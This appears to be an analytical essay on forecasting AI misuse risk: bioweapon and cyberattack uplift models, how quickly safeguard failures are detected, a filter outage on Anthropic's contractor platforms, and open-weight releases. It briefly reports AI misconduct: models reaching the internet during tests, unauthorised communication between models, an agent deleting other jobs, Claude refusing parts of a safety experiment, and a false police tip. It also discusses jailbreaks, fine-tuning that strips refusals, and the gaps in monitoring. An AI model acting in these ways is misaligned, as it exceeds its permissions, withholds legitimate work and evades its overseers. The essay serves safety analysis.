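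Laboratory success was much harder to estimate. Some experts he interviewed thought most novices could manage it, while others thought even a PhD would struggle. He also used past terrorist plots and a survey to estimate how long people would keep trying. Of those willing to put in a month, he estimated that about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. Most of the STEM graduates who could succeed today are among the few who would keep trying longest, so AI would have to help people succeed within three to six months to make a large difference.

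The third parameter covers everything that an experiment in a well-equipped laboratory leaves out, such as obtaining materials and avoiding police attention. One of Righetti's comparisons was a database in which 10 of 48 individuals who had tried to get a biological weapon succeeded. His summary tables mistakenly describe this parameter as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". In the text he defines it as a success rate, and his results of 981,000 capable people and an annual risk of about 1% fit that definition. If 65% and 26% were failure rates, the scenario would produce about 3.1 million capable people and an annual risk of 2.7%.

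Righetti puts the share who would try at 0.03 per million, which lies between two reference rates. He found roughly two comparable cases among STEM graduates in 30 years, or 0.01 per million people per year, while attempts to assassinate US presidents come to about 0.1 per million. He considers this parameter the hardest to improve with research, though governments may have private information about foiled plots.

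Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three guesses: a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, rounded to 20%.

### Why the multiplication does not match

For the PhDs, 150,000 × 20% × 65% gives 19,500 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the annual chance that one of them attacks is 0.59%. STEM graduates add 0.16% and everyone else 0.03%, for a total of about 0.77%. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.15%. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives 1.13%.

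Righetti did not simply multiply. He gave each parameter a range, drew random values from the ranges 100,000 times and reported the median outcome.

| | Multiplying the table | Righetti's median | Righetti's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk, baseline | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.02–1.4% |
| Annual risk, AI scenario | 1.13% | about 1.0% | 0.15–13% |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 3,800 | 2,000 | 146–35,000 |
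| Deaths per year, AI scenario | 28,000 | 14,000 | 1,200–305,000 |

The probabilities nearly match, but the deaths are off by a factor of two because the table mixes medians and means. The PhDs' rate of 0.3 attempts per million is ten times the bottom of its range (0.03) and a tenth of the top (3). That makes it the median of a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. For deaths, a lognormal distribution with the given range of 0.1 million to 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, so Righetti's 2.5 million is close to a mean. Multiplying a median by a mean gives neither the median nor the mean of the result.

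A cost-benefit test for a release decision needs the mean number of deaths. Righetti calls his 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths", but they are the medians of his simulations. Lognormal curves fitted to his medians and intervals have means of roughly 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. On his figures, the AI scenario adds 12,000 deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion at the value the US government places on a life. On the means, it adds about 50,000 deaths a year, a loss of more than $400 billion. This rough calculation suggests that the difference between the medians understates the expected loss by a factor of about four.

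### Which assumptions do the work

Changing the parameters one at a time shows where the increase comes from.

| Change, in this order | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.58% |
| Other people's laboratory success rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| STEM graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

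The imagined trial would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the increase. The others are sensible judgements by Righetti about what else would be true if AI could help STEM graduates that much. Because the changes multiply each other, the share of the increase credited to each depends on the order in which they are made. In Righetti's simulations, raising STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their rate of attempts to one per million alone leaves it below 33,000. Doing both takes it above 100,000.

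The planning condition changes nothing in the table because Righetti assumes that AI's help with operations roughly cancels out the lower average ability of the extra people who reach that stage. An assumption like this would be easy to miss in a release document that gave only the verdict.

The scenario also changes which group accounts for most of the chance of an attack, from PhDs in the baseline (about three-quarters) to STEM graduates with AI (about 60%). Most of the uncertainty in the baseline comes from how many PhDs want to cause an epidemic and how bad the worst epidemics could be, neither of which a laboratory can test.

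Hong and colleagues' trial did not meet Righetti's laboratory condition, since the AI group did slightly worse than the internet-only group, but it did not clearly rule the condition out. The top of the confidence interval is 2.62 times the internet-only rate of 6.6%, or about 17%, which would be a gain of more than ten percentage points. The tasks were also simpler than the full procedure Righetti has in mind. A developer could cite the trial as evidence, though not proof, that mid-2025 models did not meet the condition.

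Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and supplied their own figures. Their median for the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median for deaths rose from about 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before giving theirs, so their agreement with him is weaker support for his figures than independent estimates would be. Some of their individual 90% intervals did not overlap.

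### A condition that came true early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey that asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters to estimate the total risk directly instead of building it up from parts. They gave the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

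Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

Taken literally, the survey then implied a risk of 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later asked their own panel about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3%. The panel was a different group of people and the definition was slightly broader, but a fivefold increase in risk should still have been visible. A likely explanation is that the first group had pictured a model from the 2030s, with many other abilities besides a good test score. o3 passed the test without those abilities, so the forecast no longer fitted the situation. Participants in the laboratory trial could also use o3, and it gave them no clear advantage.

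A conditional forecast is more useful if its condition is close to the harm. The first survey also included such a condition, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. This is lower than the estimate for a high score on a troubleshooting test, though it is hard to see why it should be less dangerous. The difference may just be noise, but it suggests that respondents didn't have a consistent picture of how the two conditions are connected. The experts' estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

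Parry and colleagues made their condition uplift itself, asking what the risk would be if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift therefore only slightly more than doubled the forecast risk, which makes sense if novices cause only part of it. If novices account for a fraction *f* of the baseline risk, multiplying their part by five multiplies the total by 1 + 4*f*, so an increase from 0.3% to 0.7% implies that *f* is about one-third. That is reasonably close to Righetti's baseline, in which people without a biology PhD account for about a quarter of the risk, even though Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases.

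After learning the trial's result, the panel lowered its median from 0.3% to 0.2%. It expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts assume slow progress, and the o3 result is a reason to doubt them. Experts have so far overestimated how much AI helps people in a laboratory and underestimated how fast it improves on tests, so a developer can't fix both errors by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

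### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough that there is data on how often they happen and what they cost, but the link between a benchmark score and an attacker's chance of success is missing.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray and colleagues tried to estimate, from a model's benchmark score, how much it would help criminals attack large corporations. They divided the scenario into six steps, from the existence of an attacker to the economic damage. Experts then estimated the attacker's chance of completing one of the steps with help from a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. This procedure, called expert elicitation, turns a score into a probability even though nobody has observed the relationship between them.

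*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, extends the approach to whole attacks. The basic calculation is

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success,

and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 groups make ten attempts a year each, that an attack has three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, and that a success costs the victim $500,000. One attempt in ten succeeds, and the damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises each chance by a fifth, to 60%, 48% and 60%, the damage rises to about $173 million. Improvements that look modest on any single benchmark can add up to a large increase.

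The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, and the SaferAI modellers acknowledge that they are not. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of succeeding at each of three steps, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is 50%, so multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But the skilled attackers complete all three steps 73% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true overall rate is about 36.5%. Righetti avoids this error by asking how likely people are to succeed in the real world if they have already succeeded in the laboratory.

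SaferAI's model also works poorly for AI that helps plan a whole attack, and for kinds of attack that don't exist yet. Murray and colleagues' experts assumed the attacker already had access to the AI's abilities, through a trick that defeats the safeguards or a copy of the weights. To get an estimate for an actual release, a forecaster would have to multiply the experts' figure by the chance of getting that access.

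### Whether guesses are good enough

The obvious objection to all these models is that their inputs are guesses, and that stating the product of several guesses as a precise number doesn't make it more reliable. Righetti himself notes that experts have used similar models of nuclear terrorism to reach vastly different conclusions.

He replies that a simple model at least lets people see which assumptions they disagree about. Somebody who thinks far fewer PhDs want to start an epidemic can change that figure and see how the total changes. Modellers add that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that experts given a broad question may each imagine a different attack.

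This is a good defence of showing one's assumptions, but it doesn't make the total accurate. Experts can agree about every step and still think the model leaves out something important. If AI makes cyberattacks more profitable, more criminals will take them up, and companies will spend more on defence. A model with a fixed number of attackers and fixed chances of success misses both effects, but an expert who guesses the annual damage directly might take them into account. Righetti's reviewers used both methods. They estimated each parameter, saw what total their estimates implied, and then gave a final figure that could differ from it, as several of their figures did. That seems better than either method alone, since a gap between the two figures is a sign that something is missing from the model.

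How much precision a developer needs also depends on the decision. Righetti puts the increase in annual risk at about 0.9 percentage points, and his reviewers' medians imply 0.5. For a release with a benefit of $2 billion and a possible loss of $16 trillion, the ceiling was one in 8,000, or 0.0125%. If the release alone brought about Righetti's scenario, either estimate would be at least 40 times the ceiling. To go ahead, the developer would have to put the chance that the model is this capable and its safeguards fail below 2.5% on the reviewers' figures, or below 1.4% on Righetti's. The decision depends much more on whether the developer can defend a number that low than on whose estimate of the added risk is right.

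## How soon failures of safeguards will be noticed and fixed

Filters, monitoring and limits on access all fail sometimes. The harm from a failure depends on how much risky use takes place before someone discovers and repairs it. Roughly,

exposure = rate of risky use × (time to notice + time to repair).

The detection lag is the time between a safeguard failing and the company noticing. Suppose a broken filter lets through 20 dangerous requests a day, and the company takes 30 days to notice and two more to repair it. In total, 640 dangerous requests get through. Halving the repair time would stop 20 of them, while halving the detection lag would stop 300.

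The lag also affects how many faults are open on the day of a release. Little's law, a standard result from queueing theory, gives the average number of open faults as the rate at which they arise times their average duration. If a serious fault arises once every two years and lasts eleven months, the average is 0.5 × 11/12 ≈ 0.46. If faults arise independently, the chance that at least one is open on a given day is 1 − *e*^(−0.46), or about 37%. If the company finds and fixes each fault within a month, the chance is about 4%.

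Some threats take longer to carry out than others. In February 2026, Anthropic said it expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. If a project needs two months of help, someone could start it at any point in the first nine months of an eleven-month gap and still finish, but no one could finish it within a one-month gap. The simple product therefore understates the value of noticing a failure early. Anthropic conceded that an attacker might get a usable plan in a single session, in which case even a short gap is dangerous.

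Cybercriminals need far less time than people developing weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In the same group of cases, an attacker spent roughly three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen API key, which gives software access to an AI model. A one-day delay in noticing and fixing a safeguard failure might therefore be disastrous for a company under attack, even if the same delay might be harmless when the misuse is a weapons project.

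### One day in five to ten

A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject, from nonuniversal ones, which work for only one or a few prompts. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It counted a jailbreak as publicly known if an ordinary internet search would turn it up.

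This allows for a jailbreak to be available 36 to 73 days a year. That could mean a new jailbreak every 50 days that lasts five to ten days, or a single one that lasts five to ten weeks. The single long jailbreak would be much more useful to someone who needs weeks of help, but both patterns fit the forecast equally well. Anthropic also predicted that it would "very likely" notice if jailbreaks were available far more often than this, but it didn't give a probability.

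In February 2026, Anthropic checked the forecast. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it launched its upgraded filters in May 2025. It had learned of some privately, from outside testers and from a programme that pays hackers up to $45,000 for each new one. Those had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent. It did not publish how long the fixes took.

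Knowing of no public jailbreaks is reassuring only to the extent that the search for them is thorough. More than 100 hackers a month took part in the programme, which is a serious effort. But Anthropic had also put less emphasis on offline monitoring, which checks conversations after they happen, saying the results had not been actionable enough. It had once described this monitoring as a possible way to spot jailbreaks in real use. Thezvi concludes from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, which suggests that those sources were missing some.

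Ecologists have a method for estimating how much two searches have both missed. Suppose the hackers find 12 jailbreaks, a government institute finds 20, and four are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 12 × 20 / 4 = 60, of which 28 are known. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses. This probably leads both groups to the same jailbreaks, so the true total could be higher than 60.

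A footnote in the February report also covered outages. If the filters went down and the model answered harmful questions as a result, Anthropic would treat this as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" a period with universal jailbreaks available. Anthropic expected such events to be rare, but one had already been going on for about nine months.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic disclosed the outage in its August 2026 report. It affected the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback on their answers. The biological filters blocked nothing there from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the new safeguards, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

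The cause was a setting meant for internal use that turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never saw the traffic that the filters would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the individuals and small groups in its threat model for known weapons. It thought an attacker could probably have got a job with one.

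The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges over 11 months, or about 12 million a month. If Anthropic had noticed and fixed the problem within a month, it would have cut the exposure about elevenfold. If it had done so within a day, the exposure would have been about 400,000 exchanges. Even if it had found the gap only while writing the February report, it would have prevented about 24 million exchanges, or roughly the last two months' worth.

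Almost all of these exchanges were harmless, so their number is a poor measure of how often risky use occurred. Anthropic's retrospective review, in which Claude Sonnet 5 checked everything the users had written, is more informative. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. That left 62, or about six a month. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

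Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The review supports this, but it could have missed an attacker. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access they needed. The job would also have given them an innocent explanation for every dangerous question. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, finding nothing concerning in them is still consistent with about 9% of the 378, or some 35 transcripts, being concerning. Reading the other 348 would have shown how many of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged were concerning.

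The review could also have missed a project that someone had split into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic is moving towards keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that one reason is to detect dangerous projects that no single request would reveal. The contractors' transcripts still existed when Anthropic did its review, but if a service deleted transcripts after 30 days, only the last month of an eleven-month gap could be checked.

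Righetti's figures from the previous section suggest how much danger there was. In his AI scenario, 0.06 STEM graduates per million attempt an attack each year, so the chance of an attempt among 50,000 similar people over eleven months is about 0.3%. Multiplying this by his estimated chances of success in the laboratory, success in the real world and an epidemic (11% × 26% × 20%) gives a risk of about one in 64,000, well below the ceiling of one in 8,000 from the earlier example.

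But the calculation assumes that nobody became a contractor to get unfiltered access. If one would-be attacker did, the risk was 0.57%, or about one in 175. The danger of the gap therefore depends mostly on whether anyone with bad intentions sought a job like this, and the review is only moderately good evidence that nobody did.

Anthropic then corrected its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Thezvi thinks Anthropic is right to worry about other undiscovered issues, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and happen at a large scale.

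### What the number could and could not catch

Anthropic made a numerical forecast about jailbreaks, so others can compare it with what happened. There were no known days with a highly effective public jailbreak, so the forecast held for the public. For the contractors, the filters were off for the whole period, about 335 days, when the forecast would have allowed 34 to 67.

It is unclear whether the outage contradicts the forecast. The forecast covered publicly known jailbreaks, and hardly anyone knew that the contractors' filters were off, so the outage doesn't contradict a literal reading. But Anthropic treats an outage as worse than a jailbreak in a footnote, and on that reading the forecast failed badly for 50,000 people. Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity by saying whose access it was predicting.

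The words "or less" make the forecast hard to score even for the public, because they also cover an expectation that a jailbreak would be available one day in a thousand. The number was still useful, because Anthropic had to quote it nine months later and say what had happened, and in doing so admitted that its repairs were slow. A prediction that jailbreaks would be "uncommon" would have been much easier to ignore.

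Even an accurate forecast of the probability of a public jailbreak would not have revealed the contractor gap, because the forecast question did not cover it. In February, Anthropic described regular tests in which it sent identical prompts to its models on its own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, to check that the filters blocked the same content on all three. These tests did not include the contractors' platforms. If they had, Anthropic would probably have found the gap at the first test.

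A forecaster can allow for an incomplete list by adding an entry for failures in places nobody has thought of. Anthropic's remark about "similar issues unknown to us" is such an entry without a probability, but there is some evidence for estimating one. According to thezvi, the August report also describes misconfigured filters that were supposed to keep certain transcripts out of the training data. Nobody noticed for several generations of models that the filters weren't working. Anthropic had also repeatedly believed that it had stopped its models' private reasoning from influencing their training rewards, only to find further leaks. These faults differ in kind from a missing biological filter, but given this record, it would be hard to defend a forecast of only a few per cent for another long-lived gap somewhere.

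### Time to notice and time to act

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They had used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. By then, the access had been open for several weeks, including about two weeks for Mythos Preview. Ninety minutes is less than half a percent of two weeks, so an instant response would barely have shortened the exposure.

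Even if a company could stop any job within 30 seconds of a halt order, someone would first have to notice the problem, realise that it is serious and give the order.

Those two things can be weeks apart. In a September letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, cites OpenAI's admission that in late May an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation. The team did not escalate the matter, and OpenAI disclosed the failure on 21 July, about eight weeks later. A 30-second shutdown would not help during weeks when nobody thinks to order one.

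Casar asked mainly about similar failures at Anthropic, whose models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident happened in April 2026, and Anthropic discovered it about three months later. It began checking its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

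Other faults at Anthropic also came to light in roundabout ways. The table combines the accounts by Casar, The Next Web and thezvi.

| Failure | Time to notice | How Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors used an API key they should not have had | Several weeks | An outside tip |
| Models reached the internet during tests | About three months for the earliest case | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
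| Filters failed to keep unwanted transcripts out of training data | Several model generations | An investigation of a recent model's behaviour |
| An AI agent worked without monitoring on a sensitive cluster of computers | Until it did damage | It deleted other jobs |
| Claude refused parts of a safety experiment | Three days | A person read the experiment's notebook |

Automated monitoring did not raise the alarm in any of these cases. The cases are not a fair sample, because a company has little reason to write up a failure that its monitors caught at once. But they show that a forecast of detection lag can't assume that monitors will detect the failure.

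In another case, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the failure. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays a report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, at most 19 days passed between discovery and notification. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world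 impact.

### How monitoring sets the lag

A developer can estimate part of its detection lag from how much it monitors. Suppose *n* risky events happen per day, the company checks a random share *s* of them, and the check recognises a share *d* of the risky events it sees. The average wait until the first detection is then about

1 / (*n* × *s* × *d*) days.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor samples 25% of the potentially impactful actions that common coding agents take inside the company. Anthropic samples 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If one risky event occurred each day and a monitor caught every risky event it sampled, the first detection would take an average of four days at 25% and 500 days at 0.2%.

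Real monitors also miss some risky events. Anthropic runs a second stage to filter out false alarms, and thezvi reports that it reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discards most of the true alarms. If the whole system detects half of the risky events it samples, the waits double to eight days and 1,000 days.

According to the same blog post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in August all happened on the traffic with 0.2% sampling. If each incident counted as a single item, the chance of sampling at least one of three would have been about 0.6%. An incident spread over 100 separately sampled items would have about an 18% chance of being sampled, so it would still usually be missed. Casar's suspicion about Anthropic's systems is consistent with these numbers.

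A company can instead scan all its past transcripts. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in September 2026 and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. A full scan removes the problem of sampling, but it finds failures only when someone runs it. A developer that ran one every month could notice any failure the scan can detect within about a month, as long as the transcripts exist. It can't do this for copies of a model that other people run on their own machines.

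Blocking actions in real time shortens the lag further. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a testing environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the lag is close to zero for the attempts it detects. The biological filters also worked in real time, but they gave no protection on the platforms where a setting had switched them off.

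Incident records make detection lags look shorter than they are, because they include only the failures that someone has found. Suppose a company has had ten faults, found six of them within a day each, and has not found the other four after a year. The average lag in its records is at most one day. The true average is already more than 140 days and is still rising. A developer that bases its forecast on past incidents should expect the next fault to go unnoticed for longer than the average in its records. It could get better data by switching off a safeguard in a controlled test, without warning the people who monitor it, and timing how long they take to notice.

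## What follows when model weights are published

After a company publishes a model's weights, copies run on other people's machines, where the company can't monitor or withdraw them, or repair a broken filter as it could on its own servers. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, counted 410,074 downloads in one month of *GLM-5.3* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore calls the risk from publishing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible".

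The benefits last too. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on nobody else changing their copy. According to an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), open weights also make advanced AI more widely available.

A decision to publish depends on forecasts for the model's whole useful life. The developer has to predict what the model could do after determined users fine-tune it, how soon an equally capable open model would appear anyway, and whether defences will improve before attackers catch up.

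### What fine-tuning could bring out

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

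Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's open R1 model with a browser. The hacking training barely helped. The model failed every simulated network attack unless it got hints, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries per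 puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how OpenAI used these results in its release decision. OpenAI considered two questions and gave no probability with either answer. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to a High level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

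This design is much better than testing only the released version, because a serious attacker will modify the model. The comparison with other open models was also cautious in one respect. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for harm, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they used fairly simple tools and small training datasets, and they could test only the methods available in 2025. Anyone can apply later methods to the same weights, so the elicitation gap can keep growing after release.

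That turned out to matter less than it might have, because other open models soon overtook gpt-oss. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. An attacker now has little reason to choose gpt-oss, but that is because stronger models are freely available.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

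A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then tried to teach the finished models the omitted material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Against every attack but one, they held up better than models with other safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which can accidentally weaken other safeguards, did not restore the missing knowledge.

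The attacks were still small compared with what a rich attacker could afford. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and by a common rule of thumb, training one that size on 300 million tokens takes less than a day on a single high-end chip. Collecting the right text is probably harder than paying for the computing. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

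OpenAI used a milder method, with less encouraging results. It filtered hazardous text from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology. This result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a fact from half the documents that contain it. But readers can learn little from a statement such as "we filtered the training data" unless the developer also reports how much it removed and how hard it tried to put the knowledge back.

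### How soon an equivalent would appear

The added risk of publishing also depends on what else people will be able to download. Suppose a model would stay useful to attackers for three years. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, publishing now adds only six months of risk instead of three years.

| Months until an equivalent open model | Added chance of disaster | Expected loss | Benefit, if it is $100 million a month |
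|---|---|---|---|
| 36 or more | 9% | $9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 12 | 3% | $3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 6 | 1.5% | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 1 | 0.25% | $0.25 billion | $0.1 billion |

With the fixed benefit of $2 billion used earlier, the release passes a cost-benefit test if the rival will publish in less than eight months. But the rival's model would also provide most of the same benefits, so publishing first mainly makes them available sooner. If the benefits arrive at a steady $100 million a month, as in the last column, the release fails whatever the rival's date, because each month gained adds more expected harm than benefit. A rival's plans can justify an otherwise harmful release only if some of the benefit doesn't shrink along with the risk. The developer's market share may be such a benefit, but it is worth much more to the developer than to society.

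Comparisons of this kind became central to the debate on open weights in 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics should measure how much risk open models add beyond the risk from closed models and existing tools such as web search. They found that research was not yet good enough to measure this. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

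Open models have since become far more capable. In a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. But web search is no longer an adequate baseline for judging the next release. Existing open models have replaced it as the baseline, and they may already be dangerous.

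Several groups now measure how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates.

| Source and date | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
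| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The two cybersecurity estimates come from different tests, and results can vary a lot between tests, so the later estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at finding known security flaws, scoring 84.5% to 83.8% on the CyberGym test. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Fable 5 scored 78%. AISI also warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects that open models won't keep up in every area.

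These lags are most relevant to a company thinking of publishing a leading closed model. The developer of an open model needs to know how soon the next open model will arrive, and that wait can be much shorter. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. K3's lead over Z.ai's open models on that test lasted only about a month, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored 54%.

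Past gaps could become a poor guide to future ones if governments intervene. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe an emerging policy under which the most advanced open models would face a security review and the most sensitive would stay inside China. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers overseas deployment of some models but exempts access through a developer's own servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). CNAS thinks China may be moving away from its long support for open weights.

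Even a modest chance of such a shift can change the result. In the invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that an equivalent model appears in three months and a 20% chance that none appears for three years. The average wait is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 36 = 9.6 months, so publishing adds a 2.4% chance of disaster, above the 2% ceiling. A developer that considered only the most likely date would have calculated 0.75% and gone ahead.

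### Whether defences improve first

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If open models catch up in six months and a hospital needs a year to fix its systems, the hospital is exposed for the remaining six months. A forecast of the gap is therefore useful only alongside a forecast of how fast defenders will act.

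Open models help defenders as well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after the safeguards on American models blocked them from helping. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks people overstate this benefit. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

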